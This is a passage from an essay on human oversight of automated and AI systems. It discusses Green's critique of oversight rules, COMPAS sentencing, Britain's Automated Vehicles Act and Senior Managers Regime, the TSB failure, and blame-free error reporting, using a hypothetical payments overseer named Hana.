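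The participants with one action also made the best decisions, because the software always left a safe action in the first nine situations. A company might reasonably restrict Hana's choices for the same reason. If it does, it should name whoever designed the restrictions as responsible for them and stop presenting Hana's click as a human decision.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

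Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects more broadly that most people can't provide the oversight such rules require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

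Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, and it moves accountability from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff with little power. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it can only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, a score has to influence them, and then its errors can influence them too. Green recommends that a system that needs frequent overrides be improved or no longer used.

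Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, citing cases in which operators did find automated errors. They also describe a method in which software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses if there is more than one. On some tasks, this method was more accurate than letting the person choose freely. Green also mentions a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

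Oversight may also work better for Hana than for the judge, because she can telephone a supplier to check an account number, while the judge can't check on the day of sentencing whether a defendant will commit another crime. Still, Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so people can miss errors that are easy to check.

According to Sterz and colleagues, critics such as Green want evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule depends on their oversight. A company can gather this evidence by planting fake changes of bank details. If Hana catches 3 out of 20, the company should not count her as a safeguard, and the manager who decides to run the agents anyway should answer for the result.

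### Moving responsibility to where the power is

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, prosecutors generally cannot charge that person over how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. The company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator instead. The person loses the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

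The immunity covers only vehicles that the authorities have approved as self-driving, so it would not have helped Vasquez, whose vehicle was a prototype that needed constant supervision. A company could apply the same principle by stating in the register that Omar, not Hana, is responsible for actions the monitor never showed her.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had taken such steps. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement, and an Act of May 2016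 removed it.

A failure at the bank TSB shows how this can work alongside company liability. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly. Neither fine fell on the technicians on duty when the system failed. A similar regime at Uber might have made one executive accountable for the number of operators and another for the brakes.

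The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect on individuals' conduct. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinions don't show whether misconduct fell. Regulators have penalised few senior managers, which could mean managers are more careful or regulators rarely pursue them. The regime also creates a lot of paperwork, and in 2025 the government proposed halving the burden.

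Another remedy is to let people refuse an assignment they can't carry out. Nurses in Texas have a limited version of this right, called *safe harbor*. A nurse who believes that an assignment would put patients at risk can request a review by a committee of nurses before starting it. The employer may not punish the nurse for a request made in good faith, and the nurse's licence has some protection while the committee decides. With a similar right, Hana could write that she has no power to freeze payments, and the company would have to give her that power or name someone who has it. People have to be willing to use the right, though, and a new employee may accept a bad assignment to avoid an argument with the manager. After the crash, Uber let any employee ask it to suspend testing over a safety concern, which is easier than refusing one's own assignment.

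Company liability matters most to victims, since Herzberg's family could not have expected much compensation from an operator. It need not replace individual responsibility. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and an employer are both responsible if each had the necessary power, knowledge and self-control.

### Fear of blame and the reporting of errors

All these remedies depend on somebody finding out what went wrong, and the overseer who made the mistake is often the first to know. If Hana expects to lose her job for a missed alert, she has good reason not to mention it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that fear of having to explain a decision can also affect the decision itself. Overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand.

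Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, found signs of this in a 1996 hospital study. She expected better-run nursing teams to have fewer recorded medication errors, but they had more. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then visited the wards and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where more errors were recorded. Most likely, nurses on the other wards were hiding errors rather than making fewer. But the study covered only eight units and didn't vary how managers responded to mistakes, so it can't show that fear was the cause.

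In 2001, a new Danish law let air traffic controllers report their errors confidentially and without punishment. The protection did not cover accidents or sabotage. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the removal of punishment may explain only part of the increase. More reports don't necessarily mean safer flights, although they give investigators far more information.

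Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations, but it could fire them for using a phone while operating a vehicle. It fired half of the 18 operators it caught. Under a rule like Denmark's, an operator could have admitted to watching a show on an uneventful trip and kept the job, and Uber might have learned that its operators could not stay attentive when working alone. The rule would not have protected the same operator after a fatal crash.

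Hana's company could adopt a similar rule for alerts. If she reported a missed alert within a day, her manager would use the report to look for the cause and not to discipline her, unless she had ignored the alert deliberately. Her name would stay on the assignment, so everyone would still know whom to ask. The manager should also compare her reports with the log, because she can't report an alert she never noticed.
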